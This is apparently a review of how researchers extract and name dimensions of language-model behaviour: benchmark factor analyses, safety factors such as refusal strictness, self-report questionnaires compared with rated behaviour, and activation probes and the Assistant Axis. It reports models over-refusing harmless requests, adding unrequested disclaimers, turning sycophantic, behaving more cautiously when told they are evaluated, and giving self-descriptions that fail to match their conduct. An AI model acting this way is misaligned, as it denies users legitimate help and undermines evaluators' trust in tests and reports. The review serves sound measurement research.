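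Krakauer subtracted the general component and examined the remaining correlations for narrower abilities. Two pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, and Krakauer named them "reasoning" (competition mathematics and graduate-level science) and "execution" (school arithmetic and coding). Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden.

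The subtraction probably causes most of this negative correlation. The general component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models are like. The two positive pairs are better evidence of narrower abilities, but they come from only 19 models.

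### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with software tools, measure something distinct from the other eight in the set. Zhu used two tests and fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

As a structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor after adjustment for release date. They did not, because parallel analysis supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but no criterion supported extracting three.

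In the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, to see whether three factors would predict better than a simple average. Zhu estimated the factors without the models used for checking, so information about those models could not leak into the predictions. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the held-out scores, and the three factors raised this to 80.8%. The reduction in squared error was small, at 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, but its 95% interval excluded zero (0.019 to 0.055).

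The tests disagree partly because, with 96 entries, parallel analysis detects a second factor only if it is fairly large, whereas even a small improvement in prediction can be detectable. The tests also measure different things. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more (0.048), so the result is evidence that a single number misses something about the whole set, but not that there is a separate economic capability. The improvement appeared with linear models, which predicted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

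### Three safety factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks and gave their factors more specific names, which are easier to test. They used item response theory to estimate 134 models' positions on each benchmark, and found three factors that explain 77% of the variance in these positions. The table below shows their benchmarks and judges, and the factor to which they assign each benchmark.

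| Benchmark | What it tests, as listed | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Not refusing harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
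| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

**Refusal strictness** has the best-supported name. Models' positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with positions on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). A general tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, because models that refuse more harmful requests would also refuse more harmless ones. If the factor were good judgement about harm, models at the high end would still answer harmless requests, and the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard should not be strongly negative.

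A separate experiment in the study also offers support. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every request, the models' estimated positions on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units. For an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of a refusal from 50% to 84%. Because the score rose this much after an instruction to be cautious, it plausibly measures caution, at least in part.

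**Truthfulness** is a more doubtful name. Two benchmarks define the factor, and they correlate at 0.52. TruthfulQA fits the label because it tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should decline, and it is unclear why refusing them should be a sign of truthfulness. Refusal does not clearly explain the factor either, because the factor barely correlates with refusal strictness (0.01).

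TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer might pair together for other reasons. Models that challenge the premise of a question might do better on both. Larger or newer models might also do better on both, for unrelated reasons. The models range from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the factor analysis did not adjust for size or release date, so it cannot rule this out. On the present evidence, a high score on the factor means that a model does well on these two benchmarks, and calling the model truthful on that basis names the factor after only one of them.

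The **contextual harm** factor may reflect how its benchmarks are scored. It pairs AdvBench with Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58, although the researchers list AdvBench as an ordinary test of refusing harmful requests, which would suggest grouping it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a response.

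This suggests a method effect. Suppose a string match counts any response containing "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A model that declines by changing the subject would count as complying, and one that apologises before giving the harmful answer would count as refusing. If both benchmarks give the same phrases the same mark, a model's phrasing habits will raise or lower its two scores together, even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common.

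This explanation is an inference from the list of judges. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss string matching as a possible cause of the factor. They treat the factor as distinct from refusal strictness, with which it correlates at 0.65, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. But a method effect could also produce that difference. If a model's scores on AdvBench and Health-ORSC depend partly on how it phrases its answers, they will correlate less with how often it actually refuses, and therefore with its score on OR-Bench-Hard.

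The inference also depends on how Health-ORSC is scored, which the researchers do not explain. The benchmark's full title describes it as a measure of over-refusal and "safety completion". If refusal phrases lower a model's score on Health-ORSC but raise it on AdvBench, a habit of using them would push the two scores in opposite directions, and a positive correlation would be evidence against the method effect. It would then suggest that some models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from acceptable ones, which "contextual harm" describes rather well. However, the factor's positive correlation with refusal strictness is indirect evidence that refusals raise scores on both benchmarks.

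A direct test would be to have a language model re-score the existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses. If the two benchmarks still formed a factor, string matching could not be the main reason they group together. If AdvBench instead grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, string matching was probably the main reason.

This concern also applies to the other factors. All four refusal strictness benchmarks use language models as judges and neither truthfulness benchmark does, so the factors match the type of judge in every case. For refusal strictness, the reversed result on harmless requests and the effect of the caution instruction make it unlikely that the factor reflects only the judging method. There is no comparable evidence for the truthfulness factor, although its two benchmarks use different judges from each other.

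### What an average of all eight scores measures

The average of the eight scores would be a misleading measure of "safety", because five of the benchmarks mainly count refusals as successes, while OR-Bench-Hard counts them as failures. Suppose a developer retrains a model to be more cautious, so that it refuses 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but also 60% of harmless ones instead of 20%. If the other two scores stay the same, the five refusal scores each rise by 15 points and the OR-Bench-Hard score falls by 40. The average rises by about 4 points, although the model now refuses most of the harmless requests in the test.

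The average pairwise correlation among the eight benchmarks is only 0.10, so the average score does not correspond to any one tendency. The low correlation also makes the average score hard to estimate from a short test. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models using 25 randomly chosen items, the result correlated with the full ranking at 0.65. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the correlation rose to 0.82.

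Reversing those scores gives a more coherent measure of how readily a model refuses, but a worse measure of what most people want from a safe model, because refusing harmless requests now counts as a success. Averaging unrelated or even opposed qualities can be legitimate. A decathlon score does something similar, and people don't treat it as a measure of a single athletic ability. But the weights must then reflect a judgement about how much each quality matters. In a plain average of these eight benchmarks, they depend instead on how many refusal tests happen to be included. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

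### Does a useful factor need the right name?

A factor's name may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast benchmark scores. Zhu's simple average predicts held-out economic benchmarks well whether it reflects ability, size or training data. According to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues had earlier used three principal components of benchmark scores to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks, and their predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or parameter count.

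The safety factors also have practical uses of this kind, which do not depend on what the factors are called. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each factor and tried the tests on models they had not used to choose the items. For refusal strictness, the typical error in estimating the full score was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for randomly chosen items. The improvement was smaller for truthfulness (0.041 against 0.048) and almost zero for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067).

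For the same reason, the results cannot show that the factors' names are accurate. A short test that reproduces a benchmark's scores saves money, but as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. A hospital that chose a model for its high "truthfulness" score because it wanted accurate answers for patients would be relying on the name. It would need evidence that the score predicts accuracy in medical conversations, and a correlation between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer does not provide that evidence.

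## Do dimensions in a model's self-descriptions predict its behaviour?

The safety benchmarks in the previous section scored how models responded to requests. Asking a model how it usually behaves takes less work, and many researchers have done this with personality questionnaires written for people. The model rates its agreement with each statement, often from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings for a group of statements to get a score for a trait such as agreeableness. But labelling a model "agreeable" implies that it behaves that way, and researchers cannot confirm this from its answers alone.

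### Human questionnaires

A language model will answer almost any questionnaire item, so a researcher can compute a trait score whether or not the model has the trait. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4, about 400 times each, and to 365 people. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher average than the people on "sadistic cruelty", but across its repeated answers, this score had a correlation of 0.40 with its score for honesty and humility. Among the people, the correlation was −0.33, as one would expect of opposite traits.

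The researchers then checked whether the items formed the intended factors. In the human sample they mostly did, although the fit was mediocre. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and one version of GPT-4, the factors were mostly arbitrary, and the first consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing lowers the trait score. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could produce such a factor. The other version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

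These models are old, and Peereboom and colleagues analysed repeated answers from one model at a time, so the result does not rule out personality differences between models.

Other studies have found human factor structures in a single model's answers. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models simulate students' answers to a questionnaire about motivation and study habits. The answers from Gemini 2 Flash produced dimensions that largely matched the theory behind the questionnaire. The paper also describes a study in which GPT-4 answered as 2,000 invented people and a clear personality structure emerged. But a model could reproduce this structure just because it has learned which traits go together in people, so the result is weak evidence about any traits of its own.

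*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether 12 models' questionnaire scores predicted their behaviour. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the behavioural tasks measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (changing an answer to match a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but hardly affected its sycophancy (0.03).

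These failures may occur because models' self-reports are uninformative or because human personality traits are the wrong dimensions for describing models.

### A questionnaire written for language models

To separate these explanations, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 statements led Contreras to keep 100 of them and five factors:

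- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** originality, confidence and willingness to give opinions.
- **Verbosity:** unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. One of these is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a scale rank the respondents. For K standardised items with an average correlation of r,

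α = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

The 16 guardedness items have an alpha of 0.936, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48. The lowest alpha for any factor was 0.930. Contreras also split the runs into two halves, analysed each separately, and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of item i in the two halves, and a value of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. All five factors had values of at least 0.957.

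But both halves of the data come from the same 25 models, so the high congruence does not show that other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

The five-factor model, however, fitted the correlations poorly, with a CFI of 0.646 against a usual minimum of 0.95. The average correlation between scores from the statements and scores from the scenarios written for the same concepts was also close to zero (−0.067). So an AI model's position depended heavily on how the question was asked, even before any comparison with behaviour.

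### Comparison with observed behaviour

Contreras then gave the models 20 everyday prompts, such as a request to explain the internet to children, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on one statement for each factor. The guardedness statement, for example, was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three language models rated the full set on the same statements, but none rated responses from its own developer's models.

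Contreras averaged the human ratings for each model and correlated these averages with the self-reports. The table's last column gives the reliability of these averages.

| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and AI judges | Humans and AI judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
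| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| **Mean** | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation between human and AI judges' ratings was much higher, at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that observers could detect.

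Guardedness is the clearest failure, because it has the most reliable human ratings and the best agreement between humans and judges. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation, but Contreras found that the scores were averages of items pointing in opposite directions. The correlation disappeared after the correction.

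Part of the problem may be that the questionnaire and the raters assessed different things. Only six of the 16 guardedness items are about declining or distrusting requests. Most of the others describe an impersonal style, and one is about valuing accuracy over agreeableness. Many of the 20 prompts, such as a question about when the Roman Empire fell, also gave little reason for caution. On the four prompts chosen to test guardedness, the correlation with self-report was 0.35, but its interval included zero (−0.05 to 0.62), and Contreras treats this result only as a hypothesis for later work.

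### Verbosity and the correction for unreliability

Low correlations could also result from noisy ratings. To correct for this, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the highest value that the two measures' reliabilities allow:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves, correlated the two sets of averages across models, and adjusted for the fact that each half contains only half the ratings. For verbosity, this gave 0.31. The self-reported scores were far more stable, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two halves of the runs. The calculation for verbosity is then:

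- **Highest observable correlation:** √(0.994 × 0.31) ≈ 0.56
- **Corrected correlation:** 0.40 / 0.56 ≈ 0.71

If the correction is right, self-reported verbosity would correlate quite well with perfectly reliable human ratings. The same correction changes the guardedness correlation only from −0.14 to −0.18, and the other three correlations stay between −0.18 and 0.26. Noisy ratings therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

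The corrected figure for verbosity is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the original correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 widens it to between −0.32 and 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. The result also depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which was 3.72 standard deviations below average in self-reported verbosity and 1.77 below in the human ratings. The scores Contreras lists for each model give a correlation of about 0.35, slightly below the reported 0.40, and removing GPT-5.4 Nano lowers that 0.35 to about 0.11.

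Contreras's analysis of each prompt separately gives the verbosity label some further support. The correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts. But self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12). The factor more plausibly reflects unrequested additions than length, and it correlated somewhat more strongly with the number of offers of further help (0.35).

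### AI judges as an external criterion

If Contreras had used only AI judges, the responsiveness scale would have looked fairly successful. It correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings. The lower reliability of the human ratings explains only a little of this difference, since correcting for it raises the human correlation to 0.26.

Developers train both the judges and the models they rate to be helpful assistants, so a judge's ratings and a model's self-reports could reflect the same learned idea of how a good assistant sounds, while human ratings may not. This would be a method effect, and adding more judges would not remove it if they all shared that idea. Contreras found that response length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation, which rose to 0.67 after adjustment for all three.

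The evidence for a shared bias is only suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but would not have been after correcting for the five factors tested. Contreras also tested whether a single common trait could explain all three correlations. If it did, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two, which is just over 0.3. The observed correlation was lower, but by an amount within sampling error.

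The verbosity ratings show a known bias more clearly. The AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, so the judges seem to have rated length more than the unrequested information described in the statement. AI judges can still be useful, since they agreed reasonably well with people on four of the five factors. But researchers have to establish that agreement separately for each concept, and they can't infer it from agreement between judges and self-reports.

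### Could the factor labels be wrong?

Contreras concludes that the gap between self-reports and behaviour is a property of self-report, because the items were written for language models and the use of human traits can no longer explain it. This assumes that the five factors measure the traits they are named after, and the list of retained items gives some reason to doubt that.

Contreras reverse-worded about half of the original statements to guard against a tendency to agree with everything, balancing the wording within 12 provisional concepts. Factor analysis then regrouped the items, and the resulting dimensions are no longer balanced. Agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity item raises the score for that dimension, and agreeing with any responsiveness or deference item lowers it. A model can therefore raise its boldness score by agreeing that it states things "plainly without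 qualifying language", and also by agreeing that it adds reminders that situations differ, even to simple factual answers. It can raise its responsiveness score by denying that it follows instructions exactly, and also by denying that it treats them as a starting point.

A general readiness to agree could therefore make the items within each factor correlate, whatever their content. *ActTraitBench* (2026) warns that this tendency can make Cronbach's alpha misleading for language models. The tendency cannot be the whole explanation here, because it should also make guardedness, boldness and verbosity correlate positively with one another, and they correlate only weakly. Contreras acknowledges that agreement may have inflated the alphas, but reports that forward- and reverse-worded items within a factor differed by at most 0.22 points on the five-point scale. A better test would be to write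 new forward- and reverse-worded items for each of the five factors and see whether the factors reappear.

The sample is also small. Contreras estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would require about 50 models. The study used 25, including several from the same developers. Individual human raters agreed only modestly, and there were few prompts. The study is therefore better evidence against a strong average relationship between these scales and these ratings than against a useful relationship for any one factor.

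### When self-reports do predict behaviour

The best evidence that self-reports predict behaviour comes from questions about a specific action. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, such as turning over cards in a gambling game, and then gave them the task. They tested 11 models, each under about 54 combinations of settings and question wording. Their correlations measure whether the same model's behaviour changes along with its self-report, whereas Contreras compared different models.

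When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between a model's stated intentions and its behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. This is similar to the link between intentions and behaviour in people. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that a model gave more stereotyped answers when it had reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

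But the questions may have influenced the behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation between self-reported sycophancy and sycophancy in the task fell from 0.47 to −0.07, although the models still described themselves in similar ways. The questionnaire had probably acted as a prompt, so a model that had just answered questions about going along with others then behaved in line with its answers.

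The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. "Honesty" here refers narrowly to how a model states and updates its confidence in factual answers. The correlation for implicit bias remained negative, so self-reports can predict the opposite of the behaviour they describe. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations. A developer who wants to forecast how a model will act after deployment needs self-reports that predict behaviour in separate conversations, since users will not usually give the model a questionnaire first.

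### Numeric self-reports and internal states

Some self-reports describe a model's current state rather than its typical behaviour. In welfare assessments, for example, developers have asked models to rate their own sentiment. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with the readings of probes, simple tools that read a property from a model's internal activations. It covered wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

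To build the wellbeing probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy or sad, and took the difference between the average activations as a direction. They checked that adding this direction to the activations made responses sound happier, and did the same for the other three states. Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked it to rate its state from 0 to 9, but kept the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation.

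The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from the response just before the question. Across the four states, a probe score one standard deviation higher went with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher. The association was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, for probe scores taken at the start of the model's answer to the rating question, and close to zero for scores taken at the start of its reply to an ordinary user message. Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much. The rating therefore mainly reflects the model's activations after the question, while someone assessing the model's wellbeing would presumably want to know about its state before the question.

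The study gives some evidence that models can report on their internal states. Adding a state's direction to the activations (steering) moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings are not just stock replies. Martorell and Bianchi also cite experiments in which models sometimes detected concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations, and predicted their own behaviour better than other models could.

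But the ratings were not specific to the state in the question. Of the four probes, the matching one was most strongly associated with the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would give 8. On average, the matching probe's association with the rating did exceed the other probes' by slightly more than it did when the labels were shuffled. Models' ratings of themselves were also almost as strongly associated with their ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings distinguished more clearly between themselves and the user, but were not more closely associated with the matching probe.

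The probes are also an imperfect standard, because they may measure the emotion that a model's text expresses rather than a state of the model. A probe applied just before the model answers may partly pick up the number it is about to give. Even so, a rating that barely follows the emotional tone of the model's previous response is poor evidence of a more private state. The study tested only one wording of each question and no model above 27 billion parameters. It does not show whether larger models, or models allowed to reason before answering, would do better.

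## How are dimensions extracted from a model's internal activations?

Martorell and Bianchi compared models' self-reports with probes, which are one of several ways to extract a dimension from a model's internal activations. A dimension extracted from the internals does not depend on how the model describes itself, but a person still has to name it. Depending on the method, the researcher chooses the name before collecting activations or after seeing the result.

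### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how this vector then passes through a stack of layers. One part of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other processes the result. Both update the same running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for each possible next token.

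A researcher therefore has to choose a layer and one or more tokens. Some studies use the last token of a text and others average over a whole response. Either way, each text becomes a single activation h, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The text's score on a direction w is the projection

s = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

### Mean differences and linear probes

The simplest way to find a direction, which Martorell and Bianchi used, is to subtract the average activation of a group of texts without a property (μ₀) from that of a group with it (μ₁):

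Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

A linear probe is trained to tell the two groups apart. In the most common kind, logistic regression, a program searches for the w and the constant c that make σ(w·h + c) as close as possible to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. Another kind, Fisher's linear discriminant, has a direct formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies among texts in the same group and how the numbers vary together.

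The mean difference and the probe can point in different directions on the same data. In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers, and there are four false and four true statements:

| | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 4), (4, 3) | (3, 1), (4, 0), (6, 4), (7, 3) |
| Score on mean difference, (1, 0) | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
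| Score on probe, (1, −0.8) | −0.8, 1, −0.2, 1.6 | 2.2, 4, 2.8, 4.6 |

The group means are (2, 2) and (5, 2), so the mean difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) as a direction. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 2. Fisher's formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the mean difference. Unlike the mean difference, the probe separates the groups perfectly.

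The second number averages 2 in both groups, so it carries no information about truth on its own. The probe uses it to cancel noise. If both numbers rise with sentence length, for example, subtracting most of the second from the first removes much of the variation due to length. Someone who read the probe's weights as a description of how the model represents truth would wrongly conclude that true statements have a low second number.

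Researchers often have fewer texts than real activations have dimensions, and Σ then has no inverse. One solution is to add a constant λ to each variance, which gives w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, w approaches the direction of the mean difference. In the example, λ = 2.5 gives (1, −0.4).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied λ for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. They measured how often a random text with the property scored higher than a random text without it, where chance is 50%. The best probes achieved 96% to 98%, and the mean differences 60% to 89%. But directions closer to the mean difference were better for steering. Several quite different directions could therefore be called a model's "truthfulness direction", so a study that reports one has to include how it was calculated.

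### What a chosen contrast can include

With both methods, as with the emotion directions in Claude, the direction's name comes from the examples the researcher chose, but the direction can also reflect any other difference between the groups.

In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 trivia questions, six times each, and allowed it to reply "I don't know". To find a direction for "unknown", they took the mean difference in activations between questions the model never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly at least once. But questions that the model declined to answer made up between 68% and 92% of the first group. As they point out, the direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. "Abstention" would be a more accurate label than "unknown", because a model can also answer a question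 when it doesn't know the answer.

Testing a direction on other datasets can expose this kind of problem. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five datasets of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses and tested each probe on all five. The datasets formed two clusters. Probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, so two probes trained to detect sycophancy can measure different things.

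They also built a deception direction without using these kinds of datasets. They had a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist and a fact checker, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. The direction had some success on five unfamiliar deception datasets. Those results support the label "deception" better than the choice of characters does, because a spin doctor and an archivist differ in much more than honesty.

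### Control tasks

A probe can also do well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no relation to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. They then calculated

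selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's success on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that memorises so well could have learned much of the task by itself.

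A control task has to suit the property being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says it is unclear how to extend the method to properties of whole sentences, which include most of the properties that matter for AI safety.

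*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to test a specific alternative explanation. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, taken from a model's written reasoning and inserted into another run, will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Position cannot explain all of the real probes' success, because they beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

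A probe can have high selectivity even if it detects a confound instead of the target property, because random labels are unrelated to every property of the texts, including any confounds. If the true statements in a dataset are also shorter than the false ones, a probe that detects length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective for truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

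### PCA and the Assistant Axis

Principal component analysis does not require two contrasting groups. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to study how activations change when a model plays different characters. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

1. With the help of another language model, they listed 275 roles (such as consultant, bard and ghost), wrote five instructions for playing each one, and wrote 240 questions that different characters might answer differently.
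2. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. An AI judge sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it.
4. They averaged the activations at the middle layer over all the tokens of the "fully" responses, and did the same for the "somewhat" responses. They kept any average based on at least ten responses and called it a role vector.
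5. They subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and ran PCA on the result.

One role can therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", which is why the reported size of the resulting "persona space" varies. The 275 roles produced 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

If vᵢ is a role vector and v̄ is their mean, the first component is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

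Σᵢ (u·(vᵢ − v̄))²

Four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for vectors with thousands of entries, but the components describe differences between averages, and averaging over hundreds of responses removes most of the variation due to the questions. In 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations.

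Lu and colleagues named the components by looking at the roles at each end. The first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end, and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. They hypothesised that this component measures how similar a character is to the Assistant, the helpful persona that developers train these models to adopt. The roles would also fit the label "professional versus fantastical", or even "plain versus theatrical prose".

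They then checked where the model's activations fell when it answered as itself. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The result could have been different, so it is good evidence that the first component is related to the Assistant. "Professional" could still be the right label, because a model's default answers are presumably professional too.

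The roles also had similar positions along the component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, although all three were given the same roles and questions. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component ran from traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant" and "bitter", which also fits the name. Steering models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to claim another identity.

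An older model, Llama 3.1 70B, was an exception. Its first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others, and the default Assistant was not at either end. Because PCA cannot guarantee a component with the intended meaning, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a mean difference, the average default activation minus the average of all the "fully" role vectors.

The axis and the first component are different directions, although people sometimes treat them as the same. The original abstract of *The Assistant Axis* describes the axis as the leading component of persona space, but the abstract of the conference version drops that description. The two directions are similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.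 The default Assistant's position at one end of the first component was informative evidence for the name, but its position on the axis is weaker evidence, because a mean difference between the Assistant and other roles naturally places the Assistant towards one end.

### Later components

The later components were harder to name and differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective entities such as "hive" and "swarm" to individuals such as "teenager" and "amateur". In Gemma, it ran from "chef" and "bartender" to "synthesizer" and "theorist", a contrast Lu and colleagues call informal versus systematic.

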